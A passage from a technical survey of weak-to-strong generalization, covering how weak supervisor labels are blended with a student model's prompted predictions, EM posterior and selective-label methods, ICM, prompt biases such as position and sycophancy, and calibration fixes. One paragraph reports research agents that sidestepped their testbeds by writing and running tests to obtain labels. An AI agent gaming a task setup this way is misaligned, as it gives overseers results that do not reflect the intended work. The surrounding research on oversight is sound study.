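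One advantage of few-shot prompting over averaging is that the supervisor's label for the new question does not appear in the prompt, so a mistake in that label cannot directly affect the answer. However, a pattern of mistakes in the example labels can still affect it. For instance, if all five examples favour the longer reply, the student may choose its answer based on length.

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of prompting to relabel the training questions, then fine-tuned the strong model on its new answers. In one task, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned to talk like a pirate from smaller models' answers. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak supervisor Falcon-7B answered in pirate style that it was John Wayne. GPT-3.5-Turbo, shown other pirate examples, kept the style but correctly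 named Paul Newman.

The researchers also proved that this relabelling can work in a simplified linear model. The weight on wrong concepts shrinks in proportion to

exp(−nρ), with ρ = c²/(36σ²),

where n is the number of examples in the prompt, c measures how closely the supervisor's answers match the right concept, and σ² is the noise in the answers. Halving c means that the student needs four times as many examples. However, the proof assumes that the weak answers don't resemble any of the wrong concepts.

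On two sets of mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo improved after training on these refined answers, while training it directly on the weak answers often left it worse than before. A student can beat its weak supervisor and still lose ability. Somerstep and colleagues count weak-to-strong generalization as successful only if the student beats its own untrained version. By that standard, the gains for GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, were limited even with refined answers.

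### The cost of blending when the supervisor teaches something new

Somerstep and colleagues also used the pirate task to test blending directly. They wanted to compare their method with the auxiliary confidence loss, but they could not train GPT-4o-mini with a custom loss because they had no access to its weights. Instead, they included every training question twice, once with the weak supervisor's answer and once with GPT-4o-mini's own answer.

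Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, training on two copies of an example with different answers has the same effect as training on one copy whose target is an equal mixture of those answers. The experiment is therefore equivalent to training on a fixed blend with α = 0.5, whereas the target in the confidence loss changes during training.

The researchers compared three methods using short versions of TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval, two sets of general questions. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 10 for content and for pirate style. The reported scores are averages over four weak supervisors. In the chain method, the weak model trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trained GPT-4o-mini.

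| Training method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of models | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Both answers | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Relabelling with weak examples in the prompt | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |

Adding the student's own answers gave much better content than the chain, but the student learned much less of the pirate style. The equal mixture should have roughly this effect, since a student that fitted it perfectly would talk like a pirate about half the time. If a normal answer scores 1 for style and a pirate answer scores 7.3, the average would be about 4.2, not far above the student's 3.8 on TruthfulQA. On AlpacaEval the student scored 2.8, which is further below the corresponding average of 4.0, so it may have favoured its familiar style more than half the time.

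The student's own answers were a good source of facts but a bad source of style. A single mixing weight, α, applies to both, so raising it protects the facts but removes more of the style taught by the weak labels, and no value fully preserves both. The same problem would arise in chat comparison if a company wanted its assistant to follow an unusual rule, such as never giving more than one recommendation. A student prompted to choose the better reply would often prefer the one with more recommendations, and a blend would count that preference against the supervisor's label even where the supervisor had applied the rule correctly.

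Relabelling avoided much of this problem because the student saw pirate examples before it answered, so its answers already included the style. But it still scored lower than the chain for style on AlpacaEval (5.7 against 7.0), and it scored only 4.1 with Falcon as the supervisor. A developer who wants to blend in prompted predictions can reduce the conflict by describing the new rule in the prompt, if the student can follow it from a description or a few examples.

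### Using the student's label only when it knows the answer

An average gives the student some influence on every question, including those where it is guessing. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* instead trains a classifier to predict when the student will be right. The student, Qwen-14B, answers science questions from the ARC dataset, and the researchers train the classifier on whether each answer matches the true label. For a new question, the classifier gives the probability that the student knows the answer. It gave 99.6% to a question with the proposed answer "cancer", which is correct, and 13.4% to one about rain pollution with the proposed answer "acid snow".

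If the probability is above 0.8, the training label comes from the student. Otherwise it comes from the weak supervisor, with a small adjustment:

label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × average label of similar questions.

The average gives more weight to questions that the student represents similarly. It can include the student's own labels, so a confident answer on one question can slightly change the target on another.

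The table compares this method with plain weak-label training and the auxiliary confidence loss. CosmosQA tests commonsense reasoning about short texts. The figures are PGR in per cent.

| Weak supervisor | Task | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 45.99 | 60.98 | 64.81 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 3.92 | −10.76 | 14.92 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21.37 | 27.49 | 35.21 |
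| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 44.79 | 59.38 | 70.83 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 17.56 | 32.85 | 40.67 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21.15 | 20.87 | 44.57 |

Selective labels did best in every row. The most useful result may be on BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, where the student did worse than its supervisor when trained with the confidence loss but not when trained with selective labels. But the margin over other methods was sometimes tiny. On BoolQ with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, a loss that used only weak labels came within 0.06 accuracy points of selective labels.

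The comparison is also uneven because only the selective method has true labels from ARC. One control experiment shows how much this matters. The researchers trained the student and the classifier together, as in the full method, but used weak labels on every question and ignored the classifier's predictions. With the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, joint training alone raised PGR on SciQ from 44.79% to 64.38% and on BoolQ from 17.56% to 33.12%. Learning to judge its own answers on ARC apparently improved the student's features for the other tasks.

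The student's own labels account for the gain beyond that improvement. Using them without the adjustment from similar questions raised accuracy over the control by 0.25 points on SciQ, 0.55 on BoolQ and 0.85 on CosmosQA. These gains are much smaller than the table suggests.

The classifier has to work on questions unlike those used to train it. The researchers measured this by the chance that it ranks a question the student gets right above one the student gets wrong, which is 50% for random guessing. After training on ARC, the classifier reached 89% on SciQ and about 80% on BoolQ and CosmosQA. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell to 48%, so using it to select answers there would be no better than selecting them at random. A classifier trained on GSM8K reached 69%, so the student's internal state did contain some information about whether it would answer correctly, but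 training on ARC's science questions did not enable the classifier to detect it.

A developer who has trusted labels from a related task might not need the student's own answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network on the weak supervisor's internal activations to predict when its labels are correct. They then train the student only on the weak labels that the network rates most likely to be correct. In tests of world knowledge, the supervisor was 43.1% accurate. OLMo2-13B reached 74.7% when trained on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% on the selected ones, and 81.2% on true labels. Identifying the supervisor's mistakes can therefore be enough, without a second source of labels to replace them. The network was trained on one multiple-choice benchmark and also worked on others, but it worked less well when the task format changed. The two methods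 used different models and tests, so these results don't show which is better.

### Anthropic's testbeds and baselines

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents searched for better weak-to-strong methods by proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. Over five days and 800 hours of combined work, they produced several ways to use the student's own knowledge without true labels. One of them, the EM posterior method, is an unusually explicit blend of weak labels and prompted predictions.

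Wen and colleagues chose Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student because the gap between them was large, the supervisor did better than chance, and each training run took under two hours. They built three testbeds, all with two possible answers:

- Chat: choose the better of two replies. The unfamiliar test pairs come from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, two benchmarks for reward models.
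- Maths: decide whether a solution is correct. Training uses a collection of 17,000 problems, and the harder test uses problems from the AIME competition.
- Code: decide whether a program is correct. Training uses easy to medium problems, and the harder test uses problems from medium-hard to very hard.

The team tried to remove shortcuts. In the code data, for example, correct and incorrect programs are equally common at each difficulty level, so a model gains nothing by assuming that programs for hard problems are wrong. The agents still found ways around the task on maths and code. Some wrote tests and ran the programs, which gave them labels without help from the supervisor or the student. The researchers therefore let the agents develop methods on chat and kept maths and code to test whether the methods carried over.

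The researchers tuned four methods by hand: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, training on labels derived from the student's zero-shot answers, and training a critic that helps the supervisor judge. They also measured zero-shot prompting with a highly optimised prompt and no training. On chat, the best hand-tuned method reached a PGR of 0.23, the EM posterior method reached 0.78, and the agents' best method reached 0.97. The agents could score their methods on the test set without limit, which inflates their figures.

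### How the EM posterior method combines the two sources

The EM posterior method treats the student's prompted prediction as a starting estimate and the weak label as evidence that may change it. EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating unknown labels and fitting a model to them.

The method first prompts the untrained student six times about each pair of replies, using three prompt wordings and both orders of the replies. Each prompt gives a margin, log p(A) − log p(B). The method flips the sign of the margin when the order is reversed, so that all six margins refer to the same reply. Their average serves as the student's prior.

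Averaging over both reply orders removes a constant bias toward whichever reply comes first in the prompt. Suppose the student's real preference gives reply A a margin of −1.4 over reply B, but the reply that comes first gets a bonus of 0.8. A's margin is −0.6 in the original order, with A first, and −2.2 in the reversed order after the sign change. The bonus cancels in the average, −1.4, which corresponds to a prior of about 0.2 for A. A preference for longer replies would not cancel, because it favors the same reply in either order.

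Next, the method estimates how reliable the weak supervisor is on each pair. It uses four features: the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the six margins vary, and whether the two sources agree. From these it computes two probabilities:

- r₁(x) = σ(a·f(x) + a₀), the chance that the supervisor picks A if A is better.
- r₀(x) = σ(b·f(x) + b₀), the chance that it picks A if B is better.

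Here f(x) is the list of features, σ is the sigmoid function, and a, b, a₀ and b₀ are numbers to fit. This is called a noisy channel model because it treats the weak label as a true label that has passed through an unreliable channel. The method has no true labels, so it chooses the numbers that make the observed weak labels most probable, averaging over the two possible answers.

This is less rigorous than it looks, because whether the two sources agree depends on the weak label, which the channel model should predict. The result is a heuristic rather than an exact probability calculation, though it may still be useful.

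Bayes' rule then combines the prior and the weak label. Suppose the prior for A is 0.2, and the weak supervisor picks A. If the supervisor would do so with probability 0.7 when A is better and 0.4 when B is better, the posterior is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.14/0.46 ≈ 0.30.

The weak label has moved the student's prediction towards A, but the training target still gives B the higher probability, so this is an override. An ordinary average of a weak label of 0.7 and a prediction of 0.2 would give the same target at α = 0.8.

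The effective weight changes from question to question, though. If r₁ and r₀ were equal, the supervisor would be equally likely to pick A whichever reply was better, so its label would carry no information and the posterior would stay at 0.2. If r₁ were 0.9 and r₀ were 0.1, the posterior would be 0.69, which favors the supervisor's choice. With a prior of 0.2, the posterior favors that choice whenever r₁ is more than four times r₀.

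Without true labels, the weak labels cannot determine r₁ and r₀, so the missing information has to come from the prior and the assumed link between features and error rates.

This gives the prompt a lot of influence. If the student's prior for A is 0.2 on each of 100 similar pairs, the method's assumptions imply that A is better in about 20 of them. If the supervisor picks A in 50, at most about 20 of those labels can be right under that prior. So if the channel model fits the group, the posterior for these 50 labels cannot average more than about 0.4, whatever the supervisor's true accuracy. If the method gives all 50 the same posterior, it will override them all.

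If the prior is sound, the method will have found at least 30 mistakes. But if the supervisor's 50 choices are correct and the student gives A a low probability only because A is the shorter reply in each pair, the method will override 50 correct labels and rate the supervisor as unreliable. Its estimate of the supervisor's errors comes partly from the prompt, so it is not an independent check on the prompt.

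After applying Bayes' rule, the method tempers the posteriors, making confident ones more extreme and moving uncertain ones closer to 0.5. Tempering usually divides the log-odds by a temperature τ, so a posterior of 0.30 becomes 0.16 with τ = 0.5 and 0.40 with τ = 2. Every label stays on the same side of 0.5, but tempering changes how strongly the student trains on it. Sharpening also makes confident mistakes more harmful.

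The student then trains on the tempered posteriors. The method next replaces the original prompted predictions with the student's new ones as the prior, refits the channel model, and trains the student a second time. At test time the student answers without the weak supervisor or the channel model.

These rounds can improve the prior because the student has learned from many questions at once, but they also count the same weak label more than once. If the student learned the target of 0.30 exactly and the channel stayed the same, applying Bayes' rule again would raise the posterior to about 0.43 without any new evidence. Before tempering, that would be the final student's target. In practice both the channel and the student's predictions change, so the second posterior could move either way. The method starts with a frozen prediction, but after the first round it behaves more like one with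 a slowly updating target.

The combination seems to have worked well on chat, where it reached a PGR of 0.78. However, some of the agents' other methods came close without using prompted answers. One reached 0.68 by training for two passes on the half of the data where the supervisor was most confident, then for three passes on all the data at half the learning rate. Another reached 0.75 by keeping only the examples whose weak labels fitted the student's internal representations. The prompted prior may therefore explain only a modest part of the improvement over the hand-tuned baselines, and the rest may come from better data selection, training schedules and tuning.

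### From chat to maths and code

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on the maths and code testbeds. They adjusted numerical settings for the new data but did not add or remove any part of the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on code, where the best hand-tuned result was about half as high. The second method recovered 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code.

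The second idea relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on code than on maths. Wen and colleagues do not identify it as the EM posterior method, but any method that relies heavily on those predictions would face the same problem. Suppose the supervisor is right on 65% of programs and the student on 55%, with independent errors. The student would be right in only about 40% of their disagreements, so overriding the supervisor in all of them would lower label accuracy.

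Using only the student's confident answers may not solve this. A base model that cannot tell whether a long program works may instead judge it, with some confidence, by its style. Success on chat is weak evidence about whether this has happened on code.

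## Stress tests with biased prompted predictions

Prompted predictions can be wrong in the same direction on thousands of questions, because of how the prompt is written or which feature of the question the model responds to most strongly. Blending these predictions with weak labels carries the bias into the training labels. Most evidence on how much damage this does comes from testing the predictions themselves or from training on them without weak labels.

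### Kinds of prompt bias

The simplest bias is a preference for one answer word. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3 chose the topic "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on a set of texts in which the two topics were equally common. The model tended to favour label names that appear often on the web.

Newer models have the same problem. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested 12 open models on yes-or-no questions with correct answers split evenly between the two, and all 12 leaned towards "No". On bAbI, a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer to about 91% of the questions and scored 59%, so nearly all its mistakes were in one direction. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), however, some current models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no".

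Adding solved examples to the prompt does not reliably remove a model's preference for a particular label. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) examines cases in which a model with at least four examples in its prompt gives almost every input the same label. In 33 of 45 such cases, the model already favoured that label without any examples.

Position bias is a preference for whichever reply comes first, or second. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of summaries in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. It picked the second summary in both orders in 794 of them, and the first in both orders in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position in that test, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first reply on 21 of 29 questions. The same model can therefore favour different positions on different tasks.

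The size of the bias also varies between models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far 21 models were from choosing each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B by 19. Small, cheap models were generally more biased, and most students in blending experiments are small.

A question's wording can also bias the answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes logically equivalent maths questions that differed in using the word "more", "less" or "equal". Models tended to give the answer that matched the word in the question.

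The choice and order of examples in a few-shot prompt also affect predictions. Zhao and colleagues gave a small version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify others. With one set of four, reordering the examples changed accuracy from 54% to 93%. The model favoured labels that were common in the prompt or appeared near its end. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

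The last kind of bias comes from a salient but irrelevant feature of the question. A model asked which of two solutions is correct may favour the longer one, or the one that someone in the prompt agrees with. This bias is harder to detect because the model may still give each answer equally often.

### How a bias enters the training labels

Zhao and colleagues found that biases from answer words and examples usually shift all of a model's answers by a similar amount. With one prompt for film reviews, GPT-3 called far too many reviews positive at the usual threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.68 made it 94% accurate. The model had ranked the reviews well but had given them too high a probability of being positive.

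Suppose the correct answer to a question is "no", and an unbiased prompt would give "yes" log-odds of −1, or a probability of 0.27. The actual prompt adds 1.5 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. The log-odds become 0.5, so the prompted prediction is 0.62 and the student answers "yes".

The weak supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.35, and the correct label is "no". At α = 0.5 the blended target is 0.49, so the label is still "no". At α = 0.6 the target is 0.51 and the label is "yes", with the switch at about α = 0.55. Without the bias in the prompted prediction, both sources would have given "yes" a probability below 0.5, and no value of α could have produced the wrong label.

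The tilt also matters when the label does not flip. At α = 0.5, it moves the target from 0.31, a fairly clear "no", to nearly undecided. Across the dataset, the tilt changes the student's answer from "no" to "yes" on every question where the unbiased probability of "yes" was between 0.18 and 0.5. These changes all go the same way, so they do not cancel out.

A student learns a regular tilt more easily than scattered errors, for a reason that is visible in the gradient. Write the prompt's error on question i as c + e_i, where c is the same for all questions and the e_i are independent and average zero. The blend adds α(c + e_i) to the training target. Now consider a single number in the student, b, that raises or lowers the logit of "yes" on every question. The slope of the loss in b is

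dL/db = average of (p_i − t_i),

where p_i is the student's output and t_i is the target. If the e_i have a typical size of 0.2, their average over 1,000 questions is only about 0.006. A constant error of 0.2 still averages 0.2. The student can fit the constant error by changing b, but to fit the scattered errors it would have to memorise individual questions.

A bias linked to a feature such as length works in much the same way, except that the student changes the weight it gives to that feature. The student probably represents the feature well already, since the feature affected its prompted answers. In OpenAI's tests with planted errors, students quickly learned to copy errors on the longest questions.

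The effect of a bias also depends on the student's input. Many reward models score each reply separately, so they cannot represent which reply came first in the labelling prompt. If the order was random, position bias acts as random error in such a student's training labels and mostly averages out, but a preference for longer replies does not, because the student can infer length from each reply. Once the student has learned a bias, changing the labelling prompt will not remove it.

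### Tests with misleading features

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets to test what happens when an irrelevant feature is more salient than the truth. They tried to get correct answers from base models without true labels for the task, using methods that included zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts with examples labeled with the model's own earlier answers, and linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations.

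One test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with someone regardless of the facts, used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, saw a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem and had to say which was better. The researchers then added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The professor was right half the time, so the endorsement carried no information, but it reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points.

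Less meaningful changes reduced accuracy less. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers added extra punctuation to one solution, and within 2 points when they changed its tense.

A second test used LIAR, a collection of political statements labeled for factual correctness and political leaning. The two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, the predictions followed political leaning. Even when the prompt clearly asked whether the statement was factually correct, the predictions from almost every method still followed political leaning more closely than correctness. The exceptions were probes that combined many directions in the model's activations.

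The results were similar for comments on news sites. With prompts about whether comments were sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as they matched sexual explicitness. The exception here was few-shot prompting with the model's own answers, a method that had failed on LIAR.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and middling ones to the opinions. The researchers measured

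½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores),

where the denominator gives the two kinds of question equal weight. The measure is 1 if all the variation comes from the maths, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every method without true labels for the task scored below 0.6, including some that ranked the maths solutions well. In a shorter account of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers explain that one few-shot method ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct.

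This is a problem for blends that use confidence to decide when the student should override its supervisor. The student may be just as confident on a question of opinion as on a maths problem, so the blend could replace the company's chosen policy with the student's political leaning.

However, Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method, so applying their results to blended training is an inference. Part of that inference is fairly secure, because they found bias in zero-shot predictions, which a frozen blend uses as its second source of labels. What a student would learn from a blend of those predictions and weak labels remains untested.

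Weak labels could help if the supervisor doesn't share the student's bias. Suppose the student assigns probability 0.8 to whichever solution the professor endorses, while the supervisor ignores the professor and assigns 0.7 to the correct solution. When the professor is wrong, the student assigns only 0.2 to the correct solution, so the blended label is correct if α is below 0.4 and wrong if it is above. At α = 0.5, the blend would make half of the supervisor's correct labels wrong. If the supervisor also defers to the professor, both sources make the same mistake and no value of α corrects it.

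### Training only on the student's labels

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) is the search for mutually predictable labels that Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for training a student at α = 1. It tries to maximise the score

k × Σ log P(label | all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where k is a constant, 50 at first. The search works as follows:

1. Label about eight questions at random.
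2. Choose another question, put the labelled ones in the prompt as examples, and take the answer the model finds most likely.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the permitted combinations and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the new label if the total score rises. If the score falls, keep it only sometimes, and less often as the search continues.

The search can revisit questions it has already labelled and correct early mistakes. The table compares accuracy, in per cent, for Llama 3 base models.

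| Task | Zero-shot | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA: is this claim true? | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca: which reply is better? | 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The reference labels for the first two tasks are true labels. For Alpaca, each reference label is one crowd worker's judgement of a pair, which is why ICM could do better.

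On GSM8K and Alpaca, the student's zero-shot answers were near chance, so blending them into the weak labels would have added mostly noise or bias. A developer could easily have concluded from these answers that the student knew nothing useful.

The search also often got stuck when Wen and colleagues started it with zero-shot labels for every question. This is probably because ICM scores each label by how well the other labels predict it, so a correct label scores poorly if most of the others share a bias. Errors in eight random starting labels are much easier to overcome, and even eight wrong ones reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately. Starting from the model's own predictions can still work, however, since the larger-scale version of ICM used in training a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant also begins that way.

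Labels can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. On Alpaca, without the rule that A and B cannot each be better than the other, the search almost always gave every example the same label, which made the labels very easy to predict from one another. The method also failed on a private preference for poems that mention the sun, which could only have been learned from a supervisor's labels. A blend would include those labels, but the student's own predictions, based on its usual preferences among poems, would weaken their effect.

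In another test, Wen and colleagues put ICM's labels in a few-shot prompt and compared them with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. ICM's labels worked much better. This seems to conflict with the idea that random errors do less harm than systematic ones, but a prompt holds far fewer examples than a training set, so random errors have less chance to average out. Labels that follow one clear concept are also easier to interpret, which helps if the concept is close to the right one. On LIAR, the clearest concept was political leaning, and labels that followed it more consistently would have been worse.

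Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues give several reasons to be careful with the ICM results in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026). One is that the original prompts ended with a space, after which Llama models are more likely to predict a number than a word. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and few-shot accuracy with random labels by more. The comparison between ICM and prompting therefore depends partly on a formatting mistake.

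The TruthfulQA test also leaked information about the true labels, because its consistency rule required answers with the same true label to receive the same predicted label. Labelling one obvious answer could therefore determine the labels of several difficult ones. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the code had labelled all 256 examples, and a developer without true labels would not have known when to stop.

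A simpler method used the model's answers as examples in the next prompt, made them consistent, and repeated the process. With fine-tuning, it closed 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on true labels. The main finding, that zero-shot answers can greatly understate a base model's knowledge, therefore doesn't depend on ICM's particular search. But the method came this close to training on true labels only with about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, true labels improved accuracy by about 10 more points, while the model's own labels mostly brought no further gain.

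### Self-training on skewed labels

Self-training can make a bias worse, because the student's output becomes its next training label. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this with CLIP, which matches images with text. They used CLIP's zero-shot predictions to label ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images spread almost evenly over 1,000 classes. CLIP put more than 3,500 images in one class, about three times the correct number.

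The researchers kept predictions with confidence above 0.95 as labels and trained a model on them with FixMatch, a standard method for learning from partly labelled data. FixMatch has the model label a lightly altered image and, if the model is confident, trains it to give the same label to a heavily altered version. Accuracy fell from CLIP's original 59.6% to 55.7%. A class that starts with too many images receives more training, so the model becomes more confident in it and assigns it still more images.

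Raising the confidence threshold may not help. Wang and colleagues found that a higher threshold could make the classes even less balanced, because the model was more confident about some classes than others. Classes that resembled others tended to receive too few labels. A blend that uses only the student's most confident predictions could have the same problem.

They then added a correction during training. It keeps a running average of the probability the model gives each class, and subtracts half the logarithm of that average from the class's logit before choosing labels. A class with three times another's average probability loses 0.55 more. The method also requires larger margins between over-predicted and under-predicted classes. Accuracy rose to 68.3% without any human labels, almost 9 points above CLIP's and more than 12 above plain self-training. Skewed predictions could therefore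 help or harm the student, depending on whether training corrected the skew.

Shrivastava and colleagues saw a more extreme failure with language models. On their larger training sets, some methods that repeatedly relabelled the data collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes. Generating a single fixed set of labels avoided the collapse. This is a reason to prefer frozen targets over moving ones when the predictions may be biased, although the student will still learn any bias in them.

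Even training on a fixed set of predictions can increase a bias. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) finds that distillation, in which a student trains on a teacher's predictions, may make the student rely more on irrelevant features, and that a larger teacher does not reduce the effect. In a blend, the weak labels limit both problems as long as the supervisor has different biases and α is well below 1.

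### Swapping the order and averaging prompts

The usual fix for position bias is to prompt the model twice, once with the replies in each order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting the verdict if the two answers agree and recording a tie if they do not.

Ties are useful in a blend because they prevent the student from overriding its supervisor on pairs where its own answer depends on the order. If the student's prediction becomes 0.5, the target is (1 − α)w + 0.5α, which is always on the same side of 0.5 as the weak label w. The student loses little by deferring on these pairs. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that four models agreed with the reference answer on 60–69% of pairs where their verdict was stable, but on only 47–51% of pairs where it changed.

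Averaging the log-odds from both orders, as the EM posterior method does, keeps more information, but it fully cancels position bias only when the bias is a constant bonus. According to the reward-modelling survey, the bias varies and is strongest when the two replies are similar in quality. Swapping the order also doesn't remove a preference that follows the reply, such as one for the answer a professor endorsed.

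Even if a model looks balanced overall, it's not safe to skip the swap, because a preference for the first reply on some questions can offset a preference for the second on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1-mini preferred the first reply on 17 of 29 questions, close to an even split, but its verdicts showed significant position bias on 24 of the 29.

Averaging over several wordings removes the part of the bias that differs between them. If three prompts add 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 to the log-odds of "yes", the average still adds 0.5. More prompts would reduce the variation around this shared bias, but not the bias itself. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes two families of instruction-tuned models with such a bias, which labelled too few messages as abusive across several datasets and prompts. The survey's sources link this to training data in which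 most examples were not abusive, which rewording the prompt cannot change.

Likewise, averaging predictions over different sets and orders of few-shot examples reduces the influence of any one set, but not the influence of mistakes that all the sets share.

### Calibration

Calibration here means shifting the model's answers to remove a bias, which is different from matching confidence to accuracy. Zhao and colleagues introduced the correction that Smith and colleagues later used, which relies on blank inputs and needs no labels. With one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, GPT-3 gave the blank input "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being a positive review. The method divides the odds of every later answer by the odds for the blank input, here about 1.62. A real review with a 60% chance of being positive has odds of 1.5. The correction reduces these to 0.93, a probability of 48%, so the label changes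 to negative.

This correction improved GPT-3's accuracy by up to 30 points. On AG News, which has four news topics, it raised the largest model's zero-shot accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%. But *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the same idea lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 on that dataset from 58.5 to 10.0. A model gets that score on a balanced four-way task by giving every article the same topic, so the correction had created an extreme version of the bias it was meant to remove. Dividing by a very small probability on the blank input could easily cause this.

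Two other versions estimate the tilt from real questions. Batch calibration subtracts the average log-probability of each answer over a batch. Bhatt and Ivanova use a separate set of about 100 questions in which each answer is correct equally often. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B with few-shot prompts. The first column of figures shows accuracy in per cent, and the others show the change in percentage points.

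| Test | Uncorrected | Blank input | Batch average | Class-balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (yes or no) | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| EWoK (yes or no) | 65.9 | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 |
| SNLI (three answers) | 49.0 | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| MMLU social sciences (four letters) | 69.7 | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

On bAbI, correcting the bias raised the model's accuracy from 59% to about 88% without changing its weights, which shows how much knowledge a bias can hide. On MMLU, there was little bias to correct, and using the blank input introduced a large one. The class-balanced set reduced bias most reliably, but building one requires true labels for about 100 questions. A developer could also use those labels to check cases where the student and supervisor disagree, which would detect other kinds of error as well.

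A correction for one prompt rarely works for another. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both accuracy and bias. Only about 10% of transfers between prompt formats succeeded, along with 10% of those between models of the same family and 22% of those between datasets. Anyone who changes a prompt's wording therefore has to estimate the tilt again.

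### Balancing the classes

Another fix is to force the labels into fixed proportions, usually half "yes" and half "no". The researcher ranks the questions by the student's probability of "yes" and labels the top half "yes". Like OpenAI's batch threshold, this removes a uniform bias of any size toward either answer.

The right proportions are hard to know. If "yes" is correct for 80% of the questions, an even split labels only 50% of them "yes", so at least 30% of the questions are wrongly labeled "no", even if the student ranks every question perfectly. In general, if the true share of "yes" answers is π, the minimum error is |π − 0.5|.

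Batch calibration is less rigid. In the same dataset, suppose the student gives log-odds of 2 to every true positive and −2 to every true negative. Subtracting the average, 1.2, leaves positives at 0.8 and negatives at −3.2, so every label is still correct. Only positives with original log-odds below 1.2 would change to "no", so the correction does harm when the student is right but not very confident.

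The weak labels can help to estimate the true share of "yes" answers, but this requires knowing the supervisor's error rates, because simply counting the labels can give the wrong share. If the true share is 80% and the supervisor is 75% accurate on both classes, it labels 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the questions "yes".

Real tasks can be far more uneven. Canavan and colleagues trained methods to detect malicious sequences of computer commands, using training sets in which either 99% or all of the sequences were safe. An even split of the 99% set would mislabel at least 49% of it. A better threshold would not have solved the problem, because the methods ranked the sequences poorly. Most ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one no more than 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best result was 87%, from a probe trained on true labels for a much easier task, comparing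 the sizes of numbers, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The same method scored only 67% with the 8-billion-parameter version.

### Biases that survive the repairs

The table summarises what each repair does to each kind of bias.

| Bias | Swapping order | Averaging prompts | Calibration | Class balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer word | Removes it in comparisons of two replies | Leaves any shared preference | Removes a constant tilt | Removes a uniform tilt if the proportions are right |
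| Position | Removes a constant preference | Helps only if the order varies | Removes a constant preference | Corrects the overall split but not each pair |
| Wording | Leaves it | Removes the part that varies | Removes a constant tilt | Removes a uniform tilt if the proportions are right |
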